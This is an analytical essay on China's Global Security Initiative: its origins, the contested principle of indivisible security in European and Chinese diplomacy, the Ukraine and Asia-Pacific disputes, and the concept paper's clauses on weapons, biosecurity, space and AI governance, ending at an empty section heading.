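# China's Global Security Initiative and Emerging Technology

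## The initiative's origins, commitments and legal standing

The Global Security Initiative (GSI) is a Chinese diplomatic programme. It consists of six principles on how states should keep themselves and each other secure, and a list of subjects on which China offers to cooperate. The subjects include peacekeeping, nuclear weapons, food supplies, cyberspace, biosecurity and artificial intelligence (AI). Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, announced the initiative on 21 April 2022, and the foreign ministry published a detailed concept paper in February 2023. China has also launched three related programmes, on development, civilisation and global governance.

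Most of the GSI's principles predate it, as do several of the technology policies now grouped under it, although Chinese officials present the initiative as a new answer to the world's conflicts. It is therefore unclear whether the GSI changes China's approach to new technology or gives existing policies a common label.

### The speech at Boao

The Boao Forum for Asia is an annual conference of political and business leaders on the Chinese island of Hainan. Xi opened the 2022 meeting by video link, eight weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Much of the speech dealt with the pandemic, vaccine donations and the economy. Xi (2022), in *Rising to Challenges and Building a Bright Future Through Cooperation*, introduced the GSI in a single paragraph that named neither Ukraine nor Russia nor the United States. The war was nonetheless the context for the proposal, and 米, 杨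 and 贾 (2026), reporters for the state news agency Xinhua, later presented it that way in *国际人士在第十三届北京香山论坛赞扬中国为全球安全治理作出贡献*, writing that China proposed the GSI as the Ukraine crisis escalated and the world called for peace.

The paragraph contains six commitments. In plain words, they ask states to:

1. Pursue security that is "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable", meaning security for every state, against every kind of threat, through dialogue, and with economic development underneath it.
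2. Respect each other's sovereignty and territory, stay out of each other's internal affairs, and accept that each country chooses its own political system.
3. Keep to the UN Charter, and reject unilateral action, "Cold War mentality" and bloc confrontation, which is China's term for rivalry between alliances.
4. Take each other's legitimate security concerns seriously, on the principle of indivisible security: no state should make itself safer at another's expense.
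5. Settle disputes by talking, and refrain from the "wanton use" of unilateral sanctions and of laws that reach into other countries.
6. Deal with non-traditional threats as well as war. Xi's examples were terrorism, climate change, cybersecurity and biosecurity.

Few governments would object to the opening words of any of these commitments. The clauses attached to them are more pointed because they concern sanctions and alliances, which the United States and its partners use heavily and had used against Russia in the weeks before the speech. The speech does not mention AI, which entered the initiative ten months later with the concept paper.

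### Older ideas under a new name

China had been making a similar case since the 1990s. In 1996 it proposed that Asia-Pacific countries adopt a "new security concept", and in 2002 it set out the idea for a regional meeting in Brunei. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on the New Security Concept* (2002) described the core of the concept as mutual trust, mutual benefit, equality and coordination. The ministry already wanted states to drop the "mentality of cold war", stay out of each other's internal affairs, negotiate over disputes and give the UN the leading role. It also held that security had spread beyond military matters to the economy, the environment, and science and technology. The American broadcaster VOA reported at the time that analysts saw the paper as a sign of China's discomfort with growing American influence. Many outsiders read the GSI the same way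 twenty years later.

The four adjectives in the first commitment date from 2014, when Xi used them to describe a new concept of security for Asia. In *Why Is China's Global Security Initiative Cautiously Perceived in Southeast Asia?*, Hoang (2023), a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, calls the GSI largely an extension of that concept, which in her view aimed to discredit the American role in the region. Of the six commitments, she found only the fourth new, with its principle of indivisible security.

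The initiative's principle of "indivisible security" may add little beyond the phrase itself. Under "mutual benefit", China's 2002 position paper on its New Security Concept had already asked states to create conditions for the security of others while ensuring their own, which is close to the same idea. China took the phrase from European diplomacy of the 1970s, and Russia was using it against NATO when China launched the initiative.

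### Holistic national security at home

Xi launched a second security doctrine in 2014, for domestic use. On 15 April he told the first meeting of a new Central National Security Commission that China needed a "holistic" approach to national security. The fullest official account in English is *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, the government's press office. It lists twenty domains of national security, among them the military, finance, culture, food, the deep sea, cyberspace, biology, AI and data.

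Political security is the foundation for the other domains. The white paper defines it as the security of state power and the political system, which for China means Communist Party rule and socialism. Officials are to plan for every other domain with political stability in mind and keep non-political risks from becoming political ones.

The white paper describes the GSI as the "global element" of the holistic approach, so China's domestic understanding of security matters for how foreigners read the initiative. An engineer in London will take "information security" to mean preventing stolen passwords and broken networks. Chinese officials mean that too, but the white paper also lists a "healthy and clean cyberspace" among its measures for protecting the party's ideology, so a website that spreads hostile political opinions can count as a security problem in the same sense as a virus. The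 second commitment, non-interference, similarly protects whoever governs a country as well as its borders.

Hoang gives the example of an agreement that China and the Solomon Islands signed in the same month as the Boao speech. It covers both the security of the islands' government and the security of Chinese interests there. If the islands' government asks, China may send police and soldiers to help keep social order and to protect Chinese staff and projects.

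This reading has limits. The 2023 concept paper never uses the phrase "political security", and much of its content, such as clearing landmines and funding African peacekeepers, has no obvious connection with party rule in Beijing. The explicit link comes from a 2025 white paper, and Hope (2025), in *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*, warns that such papers may be used for messaging and may not be authoritative statements of policy. The domestic doctrine is a good reason to ask whose security a passage refers to, but it doesn't settle the answer.

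### The concept paper and its legal form

Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, presented *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) on 21 February 2023 at one of the ministry's policy forums. The paper has four parts: a short background, the six commitments with a paragraph on each, twenty priorities for cooperation, and five sets of platforms for that cooperation. The first few priorities concern the UN, relations among major powers, nuclear weapons and arms control. The next group covers conflicts and regions, from Southeast Asia to the Pacific islands. The last ten are mostly cross-border subjects, with information security, biosecurity, AI and outer space grouped together.

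Qin called the twenty priorities "highly action-oriented", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper Demonstrates China's Firm Resolve* (2023). But the verbs in the list are softer, mostly "support", "promote", "strengthen" and "encourage", and the list sets few deadlines and names few parties. The only pledge with a number is an offer of 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years.

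Legally, the GSI is a statement of policy. The concept paper includes no treaty or procedure for joining, names no members, and sets up no secretariat or separate budget. The only funds it mentions already existed, such as a trust fund that China runs with the UN and another for countries along the Mekong River. It ends by inviting "all parties" to take part and add to the initiative's substance.

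No state can therefore breach the GSI, and China has no legal obligations under it. The binding rules in this area come from treaties that the paper cites, such as the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, which apply to their parties whether or not they endorse the initiative. China has previously been more open to legally binding security cooperation. In 2002 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that cooperation under the new security concept could take "relatively strong binding force". It cited the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a grouping of China, Russia and Central Asian states, whose members had signed agreements on border forces and a convention against terrorism.

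The initiative has no members, but by China's count, which 米 and colleagues reported, more than 130 countries and international organisations supported it at the end of 2025, and more than 140 documents between China and others mentioned it. The strength of this support varies widely. Reading the joint statements of 2022 and early 2023, Hoang found that Cambodia "supports" the GSI, that Indonesia merely "takes note" of it, and that Vietnam recognised it only on the basis of the UN Charter. Singapore's prime minister endorsed the sister initiative on development but not the GSI. In a 2023 survey of Southeast Asian respondents that Hoang cites, 44.5% had little or no confidence that the GSI would benefit the region, while 27.4% were confident.

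### The forums, and one of them at work

Since the GSI has no institution of its own, China pursues it through other bodies. The concept paper lists the UN General Assembly and Security Council first, followed by groupings in which China has great influence, such as the SCO and BRICS (originally Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). It then lists security conferences that China hosts, including one on Africa, one on the Middle East, a policing forum in Lianyungang, and the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, the main one for defence.

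The Xiangshan Forum began in 2006, sixteen years before the GSI, as a "Track II" meeting, meaning talks among scholars without officials. It has since become a "Track 1.5" meeting, in which officials and scholars both take part but nobody negotiates on a government's behalf. The director of its secretariat now calls it an important platform for cooperation under the GSI, according to Xinhua's *China urges joint efforts to address security challenges as int'l forum closes* (2026).

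The thirteenth forum ran from 15 to 17 September 2026 under the theme "Build Consensus on Stability, Advance Security Governance Together". China Military Online's *13th Beijing Xiangshan Forum All Set on Schedule* (2026) announced four plenary and eight parallel sessions, with the China-Africa security forum held alongside. Xinhua put attendance at nearly 2,000 people from more than 100 countries, regions and international organisations. *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026), a report by Singapore's CNA, put the figure slightly lower, at nearly 100 countries and regions, and noted that Singapore's defence minister and North Korea's vice defence minister were among the guests. China's defence minister, Dong Jun, opened the forum with the 2014 formula that security should be common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable. The forum does bring adversaries together.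 Feng and Li (2026), in *Beijing Xiangshan Forum opens with calls for consensus, common security*, reported that Russian and Ukrainian representatives shared a panel and that Americans and Iranians attended the same discussion.

The session on AI took place on 15 September, the day before the formal opening. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) National University of Defense Technology moderated it. *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (Feng and Shen, 2026) lists the other two speakers as Vladimir Norov, a former secretary-general of the SCO, and Obaid Al Ketbi, a former general from the United Arab Emirates. Al Ketbi called for governments to draw red lines for military AI and for security audits of multinational AI companies operating in conflict zones. Norov welcomed China's proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation.

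Norov also thought a complete ban on military AI was unrealistic. The Chinese news site's reporter 谢 (2026) writes in *第十三届北京香山论坛|与会人士呼吁凝聚共识，推动人工智能向善发展* that Norov instead proposed borrowing from nuclear arms control, with a system through which governments, companies and laboratories would notify each other of high-risk military uses.

Individuals made these suggestions, and nobody present had the power to adopt them. At another session the next day, Zhao Weibin, a researcher from the forum's secretariat, complained of too much "soft law" and a lack of hard law. She was talking about outer space, but several experts told the PLA's newspaper that the same was true of new technology in general, according to 中国军网's *直面风险挑战 探寻解决之道* (2026). The GSI is also soft law, since it is not legally binding.

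The AI session is also weak evidence that the GSI shapes the discussion, because speakers cited other Chinese initiatives even though the organisers link the platform to the GSI. 米 and colleagues write that several speakers brought up the Global Governance Initiative, which China launched in 2025. Zhu cited the Global AI Governance Initiative.

### One word for safety and security

The English title of that session was "Strengthening International AI Safety Governance", whereas the English version of the concept paper uses the term "AI security governance". The Chinese word translated as "safety" in the title, *anquan* (安全), also means "security", so the difference may come only from the translation and not from a change of subject by China between 2023 and 2026.

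English-speaking engineers usually distinguish safety from security. Safety concerns accidents and unintended harm, such as a car misreading a road sign, while security concerns adversaries, such as someone hacking the car. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese technical vocabulary, gives the example of Britain's AI Safety Institute, which replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. If both words are translated as *anquan*, the old and new names are identical in Chinese. The paper recommends a different term, *anbao* (安保), for security in engineering documents, because risk reviews and standards are ambiguous without one. Official translators choose case by case. In one sentence of the 2025 white paper, they translate *anquan* as "safety" where it concerns the people and as "security" where it concerns politics.

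The ambiguity matters for AI because foreign governments and companies want to know whether China fears the same things they do. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, found that the double meaning often makes it unclear what kind of extreme risk a Chinese author has in mind. Its researcher Matt Sheehan argues that "AI *anquan*" in Chinese policy documents has begun to cover international concerns, including that AI could threaten human existence. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about that reading. It discusses a pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese firms signed in December 2024, which was presented in English as a commitment to AI safety, and treats the apparent shared understanding as imagined. Readers cannot tell from the word alone which reading is right, so they have to look at which harms a given text lists. The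 white paper lists both AI and political security under *anquan*.

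## Indivisible security and the rejection of military blocs

The GSI's central doctrine is its fourth commitment, indivisible security. It holds, roughly, that states depend on one another, so a state that frightens its neighbours will not stay safe for long and should take their reasonable fears into account before it acts. On this view, military alliances eventually leave everyone less safe because they protect some states against others. NATO's members have signed several documents that contain the first part of this reasoning, but they reject the conclusion about alliances because the same documents give every state the right to join one.

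### The European bargain

The phrase "indivisible security" entered European diplomacy through the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a Cold War negotiation between the Soviet bloc, the West and neutral states. Thirty-five governments adopted its concluding document, *The Helsinki Final Act* (CSCE, 1975). The preamble recognises "the indivisibility of security in Europe" without defining it. Under the first of the ten principles that follow, each state may join an alliance, stay out of one or be neutral. Other principles forbid the use of force, require respect for human rights, and rule out economic coercion meant to bend another state's sovereign decisions. The signatories agreed to interpret each principle in light of the others.

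None of the ten principles forbids a state from gaining security at another's expense. In *A Letter from Moscow*, Graef and Kühn (2022) date the wording of that rule to a 1992 CSCE summit. During the Cold War, they argue, Western governments took indivisibility to mean above all that human rights should also apply in the Eastern Bloc, while Moscow wanted recognition of its power and territorial influence. The duty that Russia and China now stress therefore comes from the early 1990s, when European governments hoped the continent would stop dividing into camps.

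The CSCE's *Code of Conduct on Politico-Military Aspects of Security* (1994) repeated the duty. It says each state may decide for itself what its security requires and which arrangements to make, but should do so "bearing in mind the legitimate security concerns of other States", an added phrase that Chinese officials would later use often. The code is politically binding, which means governments promised to follow it, but it is not a treaty.

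Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the successor to the CSCE, adopted the *Charter for European Security* (1999) in Istanbul. One paragraph of the charter lets each state choose or change its alliances and requires it to respect the same freedom in others. The same paragraph bars states from strengthening their security at the expense of other states and from treating any part of the region as their sphere of influence. It has no rule for cases in which one state's choice of alliance alarms another.

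### Russia's case against NATO enlargement

In December 2021, while building up troops near Ukraine, Russia sent the United States and NATO two draft treaties. The texts appear in MEMRI's *Confidential NATO, U.S. Responses To Russian Demand For Security Guarantees* (2022). Both drafts begin with indivisible security in Article 1 and go on to specific demands, including an end to NATO's eastward enlargement. The draft with NATO names Ukraine and would have barred each party from creating situations that "could be perceived as a threat" to another's national security. Under that wording, the state that felt threatened would decide whether a threat existed, so each side could have objected to almost any defensive measure by the other.

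In their replies of 26 January 2022, the United States and NATO refused to close the alliance to new members. But Washington offered to discuss a mutual commitment to keep offensive ground-launched missiles and permanent combat forces out of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals* (2022). In its reply, Washington described indivisibility as "one concept in the rich context of the many commitments" that OSCE states had made to each other (quoted in Graef and Kühn).

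Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, answered in a letter to Western foreign ministers, which a German journal published as *Die westlichen Länder nehmen sich nur die für sie passenden Elemente heraus* (Lawrow, 2022). He argued that the Istanbul paragraph makes the freedom to choose alliances conditional on the duty not to gain at others' expense, and that Western governments quote only the freedom. He also cited the 1994 code's reference to "legitimate security concerns".

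The wording gives Lavrov some support, since the freedom and the duty appear together. But neither text requires a state to get a neighbour's consent before joining an alliance. A state that bears a concern in mind has to consider it, but still makes its own decision.

The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) went further in *Contested Interpretations of the Indivisibility of Security* (2022), arguing that the freedom to shape one's own security policy follows from sovereignty, so NATO's existence and growth cannot in themselves breach the principle. It added that NATO had taken Russian fears into account in 1997 by voluntarily limiting its deployments in new member states, and that Russia's own aggression had pushed its neighbours to change their policies.

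Graef and Kühn find that both sides interpret indivisible security selectively. Western governments treat it mainly as the right to join alliances, while Russia treats it as the duty of restraint and leaves out human rights and the ban on force. Graef and Kühn agree that Russia was undermining the European order by demanding a veto over enlargement, but they also think Western governments failed to admit that indivisible security had become real only for the West. Russia has continued to rely on the principle. According to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World, Lavrov said that talks with the United States on guarantees for Ukraine had stalled because Russia insisted on including the principle.

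### How China came to use it

The phrase "indivisible security" takes its meaning in the GSI from European diplomacy, but the Chinese wording is older. For *The Chinese Offer of a Global Security Initiative* (2023), Zha Daojiong, a scholar at Peking University, searched the archive of *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. He found the first use in June 1954, in connection with Korea. Chinese writers regularly described China's security as indivisible from North Korea's into the 1960s. The phrase appeared about sixty times before the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, sometimes in quotations from American, European and Japanese sources.

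The phrase "indivisible security" can be used to justify alliances as well as to condemn them. In early Korean usage, it meant something closer to solidarity between partners than to restraint towards rivals. NATO's 2010 strategy, which Graef and Kühn cite, similarly described missile defence as a contribution to the "indivisible security of the Alliance".

China took up Russia's version of indivisible security in the weeks before the invasion of Ukraine. On 27 January 2022 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the US secretary of state that it was necessary to stop expanding military blocs and to address Russia's legitimate security concerns, according to *Timeline of key events leading up to the invasion* by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. On 4 February Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Beijing and issued the *Russia-China Joint Statement on International Relations, February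 4, 2022* (Russia and China, 2022), which rejected security at the expense of other states and opposed both further NATO enlargement and "closed bloc structures" in the Asia-Pacific. In it, China also supported Russia's proposals for legally binding security guarantees in Europe. According to PISM's *Xi-Putin Meeting*, the statement marked the first time China had explicitly backed Russia against NATO's enlargement.

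Xi announced the GSI eleven weeks later. That day, the Reuters report *China's Xi proposes 'global security initiative', without giving details* (Yao and Tian, 2022) noted that Russia also endorsed indivisible security and that Xi had not explained how to put it into practice.

### The concept paper's version

The 2023 concept paper from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs widens the principle in two directions. It applies to the whole world, since "humanity is an indivisible security community", and it covers far more than armies. The ministry lists four pairs that it considers indivisible:

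- **Individual and common security.** This is the European idea that one state's safety depends on the safety of others.
- **Traditional and non-traditional security.** Harm from disease, cyberattack or a broken supply chain can count alongside military harm.
- **Security rights and security obligations.** A state that wants others to respect its fears owes them the same.
- **Security and development.** Damage to a country's economic growth can count as damage to its security.

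The paper also asks governments to address the "legitimate and reasonable security concerns" of all countries. It does not define either adjective.

The GSI paper does not include a freedom to choose alliances, although this omission does not amount to a prohibition. Its second commitment protects each country's right to choose its social system and development path. The first Helsinki principle contains that right too, but also includes the right to join alliances. A defender of the GSI could answer that the freedom is implicit, because the paper upholds sovereignty and the UN Charter, which recognises collective self-defence.

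The third commitment condemns "bloc confrontation" and "hegemonism", China's term for domination by a powerful state, as contrary to the spirit of the Charter. The fifth repeats Xi's criticism of unilateral sanctions and of states applying their laws abroad, which the paper calls "long-arm jurisdiction". Formally, China objects to confrontation between blocs, not to every alliance, but Chinese officials have often dropped that distinction. In a March 2022 speech, *Address by Vice Foreign Minister Le Yucheng*, Le called military blocs a relic of the Cold War and argued that NATO should have disappeared along with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

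### The security dilemma

Indivisible security is meant to solve the security dilemma, a standard concept in international relations. A state that fears an attack might buy air-defence missiles. Its neighbour cannot be sure of its intentions, and knows that a country with good defences can attack others at less risk. The neighbour therefore arms too, which the first state takes as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up spending more without becoming safer, even though neither wanted a war.

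Liu Xuelian of Jilin University argues in a *People's Daily* article that alliances worsen the security dilemma. A state too weak to protect itself looks for allies, the alliance usually targets a third country, and that country then has a new reason to be afraid. The newsletter Tracking People's Daily translated the article in *The 'New Security Theory' of Xi's Global Security Initiative*.

Under indivisible security, each state would consider how much fear its policies cause in others, and so would choose less threatening ways to defend itself. This could help when both sides are defensive and misread each other, but it requires reliable information, because a promise of restraint does little to reassure a neighbour who cannot check it. Graef and Kühn describe how European states introduced modest measures for observing military activities in the Final Act, then turned them into verifiable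 commitments at a conference in Stockholm between 1984 and 1986. The concept paper encourages states to build "mutual security confidence" but offers no comparable scheme of notifications or inspections.

The principle of indivisible security helps less when one side intends to attack, because restraint by the other side may invite the attack and an alliance may prevent it. Before applying the principle, a government has to decide whether its neighbour intends to attack, and the two sides usually disagree about this.

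### An example with computer chips

Suppose state A makes the world's most advanced computer chips and stops selling them to state B because B's army could use them in weapons. Most of B's chips go into phones, hospitals and factories, but the army buys from the same suppliers.

A can defend the ban by citing indivisible security. If sales continue, B's forces will grow stronger and B will gain security at A's expense. A's fear is reasonable because it cannot tell which chips will end up in weapons, and B must take reasonable fears seriously.

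B can attack the ban on the same grounds, arguing that its army will fall behind without the chips and that A is therefore gaining security at B's expense. The four pairs give B another argument. The ban slows B's industry, and if security and development are indivisible, that economic damage is a security matter too. *Deep Comprehension of the Global Security Initiative*, by scholars at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, reads the principle broadly enough to support B. It complains that the neglect of others' concerns has spread to economics, science and technology, and it criticises "decoupling and cutting off supplies". If A also threatens to punish companies in other countries that sell to B, B can complain of long-arm jurisdiction.

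Both states have invoked the principle correctly, so someone has to judge between them. If B decides whether its own concern is legitimate, it can veto A's export ban, much as Russia's draft treaty would have given each side a veto over the other's defences. If A decides, it will find its own fear reasonable and keep the ban. The concept paper names no outside judge to weigh the two claims. It calls the UN the main platform for global security governance, but any permanent member of the Security Council can block its decisions, and a dispute over advanced chips could easily involve one of them.

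The paper leans towards B on the means A has used, since it criticises unilateral sanctions but not armies' use of imported civilian technology. But it objects only to "abusing" sanctions, so a judge would still have to decide whether A had abused them. The paper also supports stronger export controls against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, so China accepts that governments may withhold some goods for security. The Helsinki rule on economic coercion is narrower and somewhat easier to apply, since B would have to show that A wanted to control B's sovereign choices.

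Liu responds to the lack of a judge by arguing that no country can define security alone. A and B would then have to talk, as the fifth commitment also recommends. They might agree, for example, that A will supply chips to B's hospitals if B lets inspectors trace them. But A keeps its ban during the talks, so it has little reason to hurry. B might respond by cutting off a metal that A's chipmakers need, and each state could then make the other's earlier argument.

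### The Ukraine test

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a real test of the doctrine because China applied it at the time. Before the invasion, Wang told the Munich Security Conference that every country's sovereignty must be safeguarded and "Ukraine is no exception", as Kinling Lo reported in the *South China Morning Post*. On 24 February 2022, the day the invasion began, he told Lavrov that China respected all countries' sovereignty and also understood Russia's "legitimate concerns on security issues", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022). Soon afterwards, Wang set out China's position in five points. In the first, he applied the principle of sovereignty to Ukraine. In the second, he cited five rounds of NATO enlargement and concluded that Russia's "legitimate security demands" deserved a proper response, according to the text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

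These positions can be consistent, since a government may believe both that Russia had reason to fear NATO and that it had no right to invade. But China applied the duty of restraint very unevenly. By its own account, Russia acted to protect its security, and it severely damaged Ukraine's in doing so. This is a very clear case of one state seeking security at another's expense, yet the CICIR scholars concluded in May 2022 that NATO was the party that had ignored indivisible security.

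According to Le, Xi told President Biden in a call that he wanted talks that would ease the concerns of both Russia and Ukraine. But Le also warned against using small countries as pawns and claimed that a NATO promise not to expand could easily have ended the crisis. His account leaves the great powers to decide Ukraine's alliances, with little regard for what Ukraine wants. The Istanbul charter was meant to prevent this by giving each state a free choice of alliances and banning spheres of influence.

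China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China later called for a European security framework in line with indivisible security, at the UN in June 2022. European governments were unconvinced. According to the United States Institute of Peace's *How Should the U.S. Respond to China's 'Global Security Initiative?'*, Europe concentrated on strengthening NATO, which declared its own commitment to indivisible security in its 2022 strategy.

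### Alliances and neighbours in Asia

Chinese officials soon extended the argument from Europe to Asia. Le called Ukraine a mirror for the Asia-Pacific and said the American Indo-Pacific strategy was as dangerous as NATO's expansion. A China Daily commentary published eight days after Xi's speech accused an unnamed country of trying to turn the region into "another NATO" and presented the GSI as the alternative. MERICS, a German research institute, linked the initiative to Beijing's worry that a US-led coalition was forming against it.

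Critics therefore have good evidence for describing the doctrine as a tool against American alliances. Henrick Tsjeng of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, wrote in March 2023 that the concept paper showed China's resolve to resist American influence worldwide and offer a security order under its own leadership. He noted that the paper names many regional organisations as partners but not the European Union, the OSCE or NATO. He also claimed that the paper clearly rules out working with the United States and its allies, but this is too strong, since the paper's second priority is coordination among major countries.

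Tsjeng also compared the doctrine with China's conduct towards its neighbours. A 2021 law allows the Chinese coast guard to use force against what it regards as encroachment in the South China Sea, where China and several Southeast Asian states have rival claims. Tsjeng cited incidents with the Philippines as evidence that Beijing was still enforcing its claims aggressively. The concept paper recommends that states "properly handle maritime differences" but does not mention this dispute. The Philippines could reasonably argue that China is strengthening its position at Philippine expense. It has responded by moving closer to the United States and Japan, and Beijing can then object to those ties as bloc-building. This sequence closely resembles the security dilemma that the doctrine is supposed to prevent.

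In China's reading, the doctrine does not cover Taiwan. The commitments concern relations between countries, and China regards Taiwan as part of its own territory, a position Russia endorsed in the February 2022 joint statement. On this view, the government in Taipei has no "legitimate security concerns" that Beijing must weigh, however much it fears an attack, and Beijing can treat foreign military support for the island as interference in its internal affairs. For those who see Taiwan as a separate political community with a right to protect itself, this exclusion is a serious defect in a doctrine of universal security.

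### Chinese replies

In defending the initiative, Zha writes that none of its six commitments is new in Chinese policy and that the GSI largely repeats the principles of peaceful coexistence that China and other Asian countries have endorsed since the Bandung Conference of 1955. He concedes that it can be read as a response to the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) and AUKUS (a security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States), but he denies that other countries have to choose between China and their existing partners. He writes that Chinese thinking rejects security blocs in general, including any with China in them. Through the GSI, China invites its neighbours to treat its security as inseparable from the region's and to manage differences through open-ended consultation.

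Zha also acknowledges weaknesses in the doctrine, accepting that governments usually disagree over which concerns are legitimate. He finds China's complaints about hegemony and blocs so broad and coded that other countries may struggle to understand them, and he criticizes them for ignoring how much the rest of the world helped China prosper. He thinks the Quad and AUKUS could provoke China, but describes their future effect as uncertain rather than as a net loss to Chinese security. If he is right, it is unproven that their members are gaining security at China's expense.

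Another Chinese reply is about whose security concerns are heard. In CGTN's *Xiangshan Forum enriches the landscape of global security governance* (2026), Yuan Sha of the China Institute of International Studies notes that Africa has about 28% of the UN's members but no permanent seat on the Security Council. She argues that Western-led conferences too often discuss Asia in terms of deterrence and alliances, while many developing countries worry more about food, energy and health. This is a fair criticism of who sets the agenda. Including more countries would help bring concerns into the open, but governments would still need a way to decide between conflicting concerns.

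Liu's claim in Tracking People's Daily is much more ambitious than Zha's. Liu sees the GSI as a new theory of international relations that goes beyond realism, which explains state behaviour by the pursuit of power and survival in a world without a common government. According to Liu, the GSI moves the focus from the individual state to humanity as a whole, replaces the assumption that one side's gain is another's loss, and joins security to development. Liu also finds liberal theory inadequate because, although it relies more on treaties and institutions, it still assumes self-interested states with limited trust in each other. As evidence, Liu cites the 2023 reconciliation of Saudi Arabia and Iran, which China mediated.

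The translator calls the article "audacious" and leaves open whether the vision matches China's actions. The theory itself also has problems. Realists try to explain why states compete even when cooperation would serve them better. The GSI's recommendation that they cooperate does not refute that explanation, and Liu does not show why frightened states would start to do so. The move away from the state is also doubtful, since the concept paper makes respect for sovereignty the "basic premise" of all six commitments. The vocabulary is not especially original either, since the OSCE was already using three of the four adjectives in the GSI's first commitment ("common", "comprehensive" and "co-operative") for its own approach to security in 1999.

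## What the concept paper and later white papers say about technology

Six of the concept paper's twenty priorities deal with technology: weapons of mass destruction and the peaceful uses of technology (priority 4), terrorism (12), information security (13), biosecurity (14), AI (15) and outer space (16). China asks for much more on weapons than on biology or AI. It wants disarmament and a new treaty for weapons, voluntary good practice in biology, and mostly discussion on AI.

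### How much each clause asks for

The firmest wording concerns weapons of mass destruction. In priority 4, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for their "complete prohibition and thorough destruction". It ties this demand to the binding conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and to the UN Security Council committee that works to keep such weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. In the same priority, the ministry asks states to fully implement a General Assembly resolution, proposed by China, on the peaceful uses of technology. It therefore wants governments to control dangerous exports without holding back civilian technology.

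Even firm wording can require little of China. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, says that the states with the largest nuclear arsenals should make deep cuts first, and that all nuclear-armed states should join disarmament talks "when conditions are ripe". China can therefore call for the destruction of every nuclear weapon while it modernises its own.

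Outer space is the only one of the six fields in which the ministry explicitly asks for a new legal instrument. It wants states to reject weapons in space and negotiate a space arms control agreement. China and Russia had already proposed one, submitting a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 2008 and revising it in 2014.

On information security, the ministry wants global rules for digital governance but leaves open whether they should be binding. On terrorism, it asks for more study of emerging technologies and better responses to them, without naming any. On biosecurity, it asks for safer and more capable laboratories and encourages scientists and others to consult the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a code of conduct for research, "on a voluntary basis". This voluntary approach does not extend to biological weapons, which fall under priority 4 and its binding convention.

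In the two-sentence AI clause, the ministry asks states to strengthen international security governance of AI and other emerging technologies, and to prevent and manage "potential security risks". It refers to two earlier Chinese position papers, offers more exchange with other countries, and supports "an international mechanism with broad participation". It also wants frameworks, standards and norms based on extensive consensus.

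The clause contains no ban, no capability threshold for stricter rules and no provision for inspections. It doesn't mention any specific risk, whether accidents, cyberattacks, AI-designed weapons or loss of control, in which people could no longer correct or stop an AI system. The "mechanism" could be anything from a yearly conference to an organisation with its own staff. China is clearer about who should write the rules. Its call for broad participation and extensive consensus counts against standards that the United States and its allies agree among themselves, so it extends the initiative's objection to blocs to AI policy.

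We can infer little about what Chinese officials feared from the risks the concept paper omits. The ministry published it less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and about eight months before governments held their first AI safety summit, in Britain.

The clauses differ mostly according to what China already had to offer. It had a draft treaty for space, so it asked for a treaty. It could point to a code of conduct for biology and two position papers for AI. This makes it less likely that officials began with the GSI's principles and worked out what each technology needed.

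The concept paper also promises "more international platforms and mechanisms" on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity, biosecurity and emerging technologies, but it does not name any of these platforms or mechanisms, and it reserves none of its 5,000 training places for technology.

### The documents behind the clauses

The six clauses refer to seven earlier documents that China wrote or backed. The State Council Information Office gives dates for the data security initiatives and the Tianjin guidelines in its arms control white paper. The official web page for the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* is dated 14 December 2021.

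| Date | Document | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Global Initiative on Data Security | 13 |
| March 2021 | Data security initiative with the League of Arab States | 13 |
| July 2021 | Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines | 14 |
| Late 2021 | General Assembly resolution on peaceful uses | 4 |
| December 2021 | Position paper on military AI | 15 |
| June 2022 | Data security initiative with five Central Asian states | 13 |
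| November 2022 | Position paper on AI ethics | 15 |

Five of the seven predate Xi's speech of April 2022, so they cannot have resulted from the GSI. The other two came out between the speech and the concept paper, but both continued earlier work. The Central Asian initiative followed the one with the Arab states, and the ethics paper refers back to the paper on military AI.

Publication dates cannot show what effect the GSI had afterwards. China may have put more money or diplomatic effort into an old proposal once it became part of one of Xi's initiatives. Most policy papers build on earlier ones, so the age of these documents does not mean the GSI lacks substance. The older documents and the GSI may also both draw on the security concept that Xi presented in 2014.

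The concept paper also leaves out the code of conduct for information security that China, Russia and others submitted to the UN in 2011, and the new version that all the SCO's members submitted in 2015. It supports a space treaty but does not name the Chinese-Russian draft. The paper gives no reason for these omissions. One guess is that, a year into the war in Ukraine, other governments might have found a list without Russian co-authorship easier to endorse.

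### The AI ethics paper of 2022

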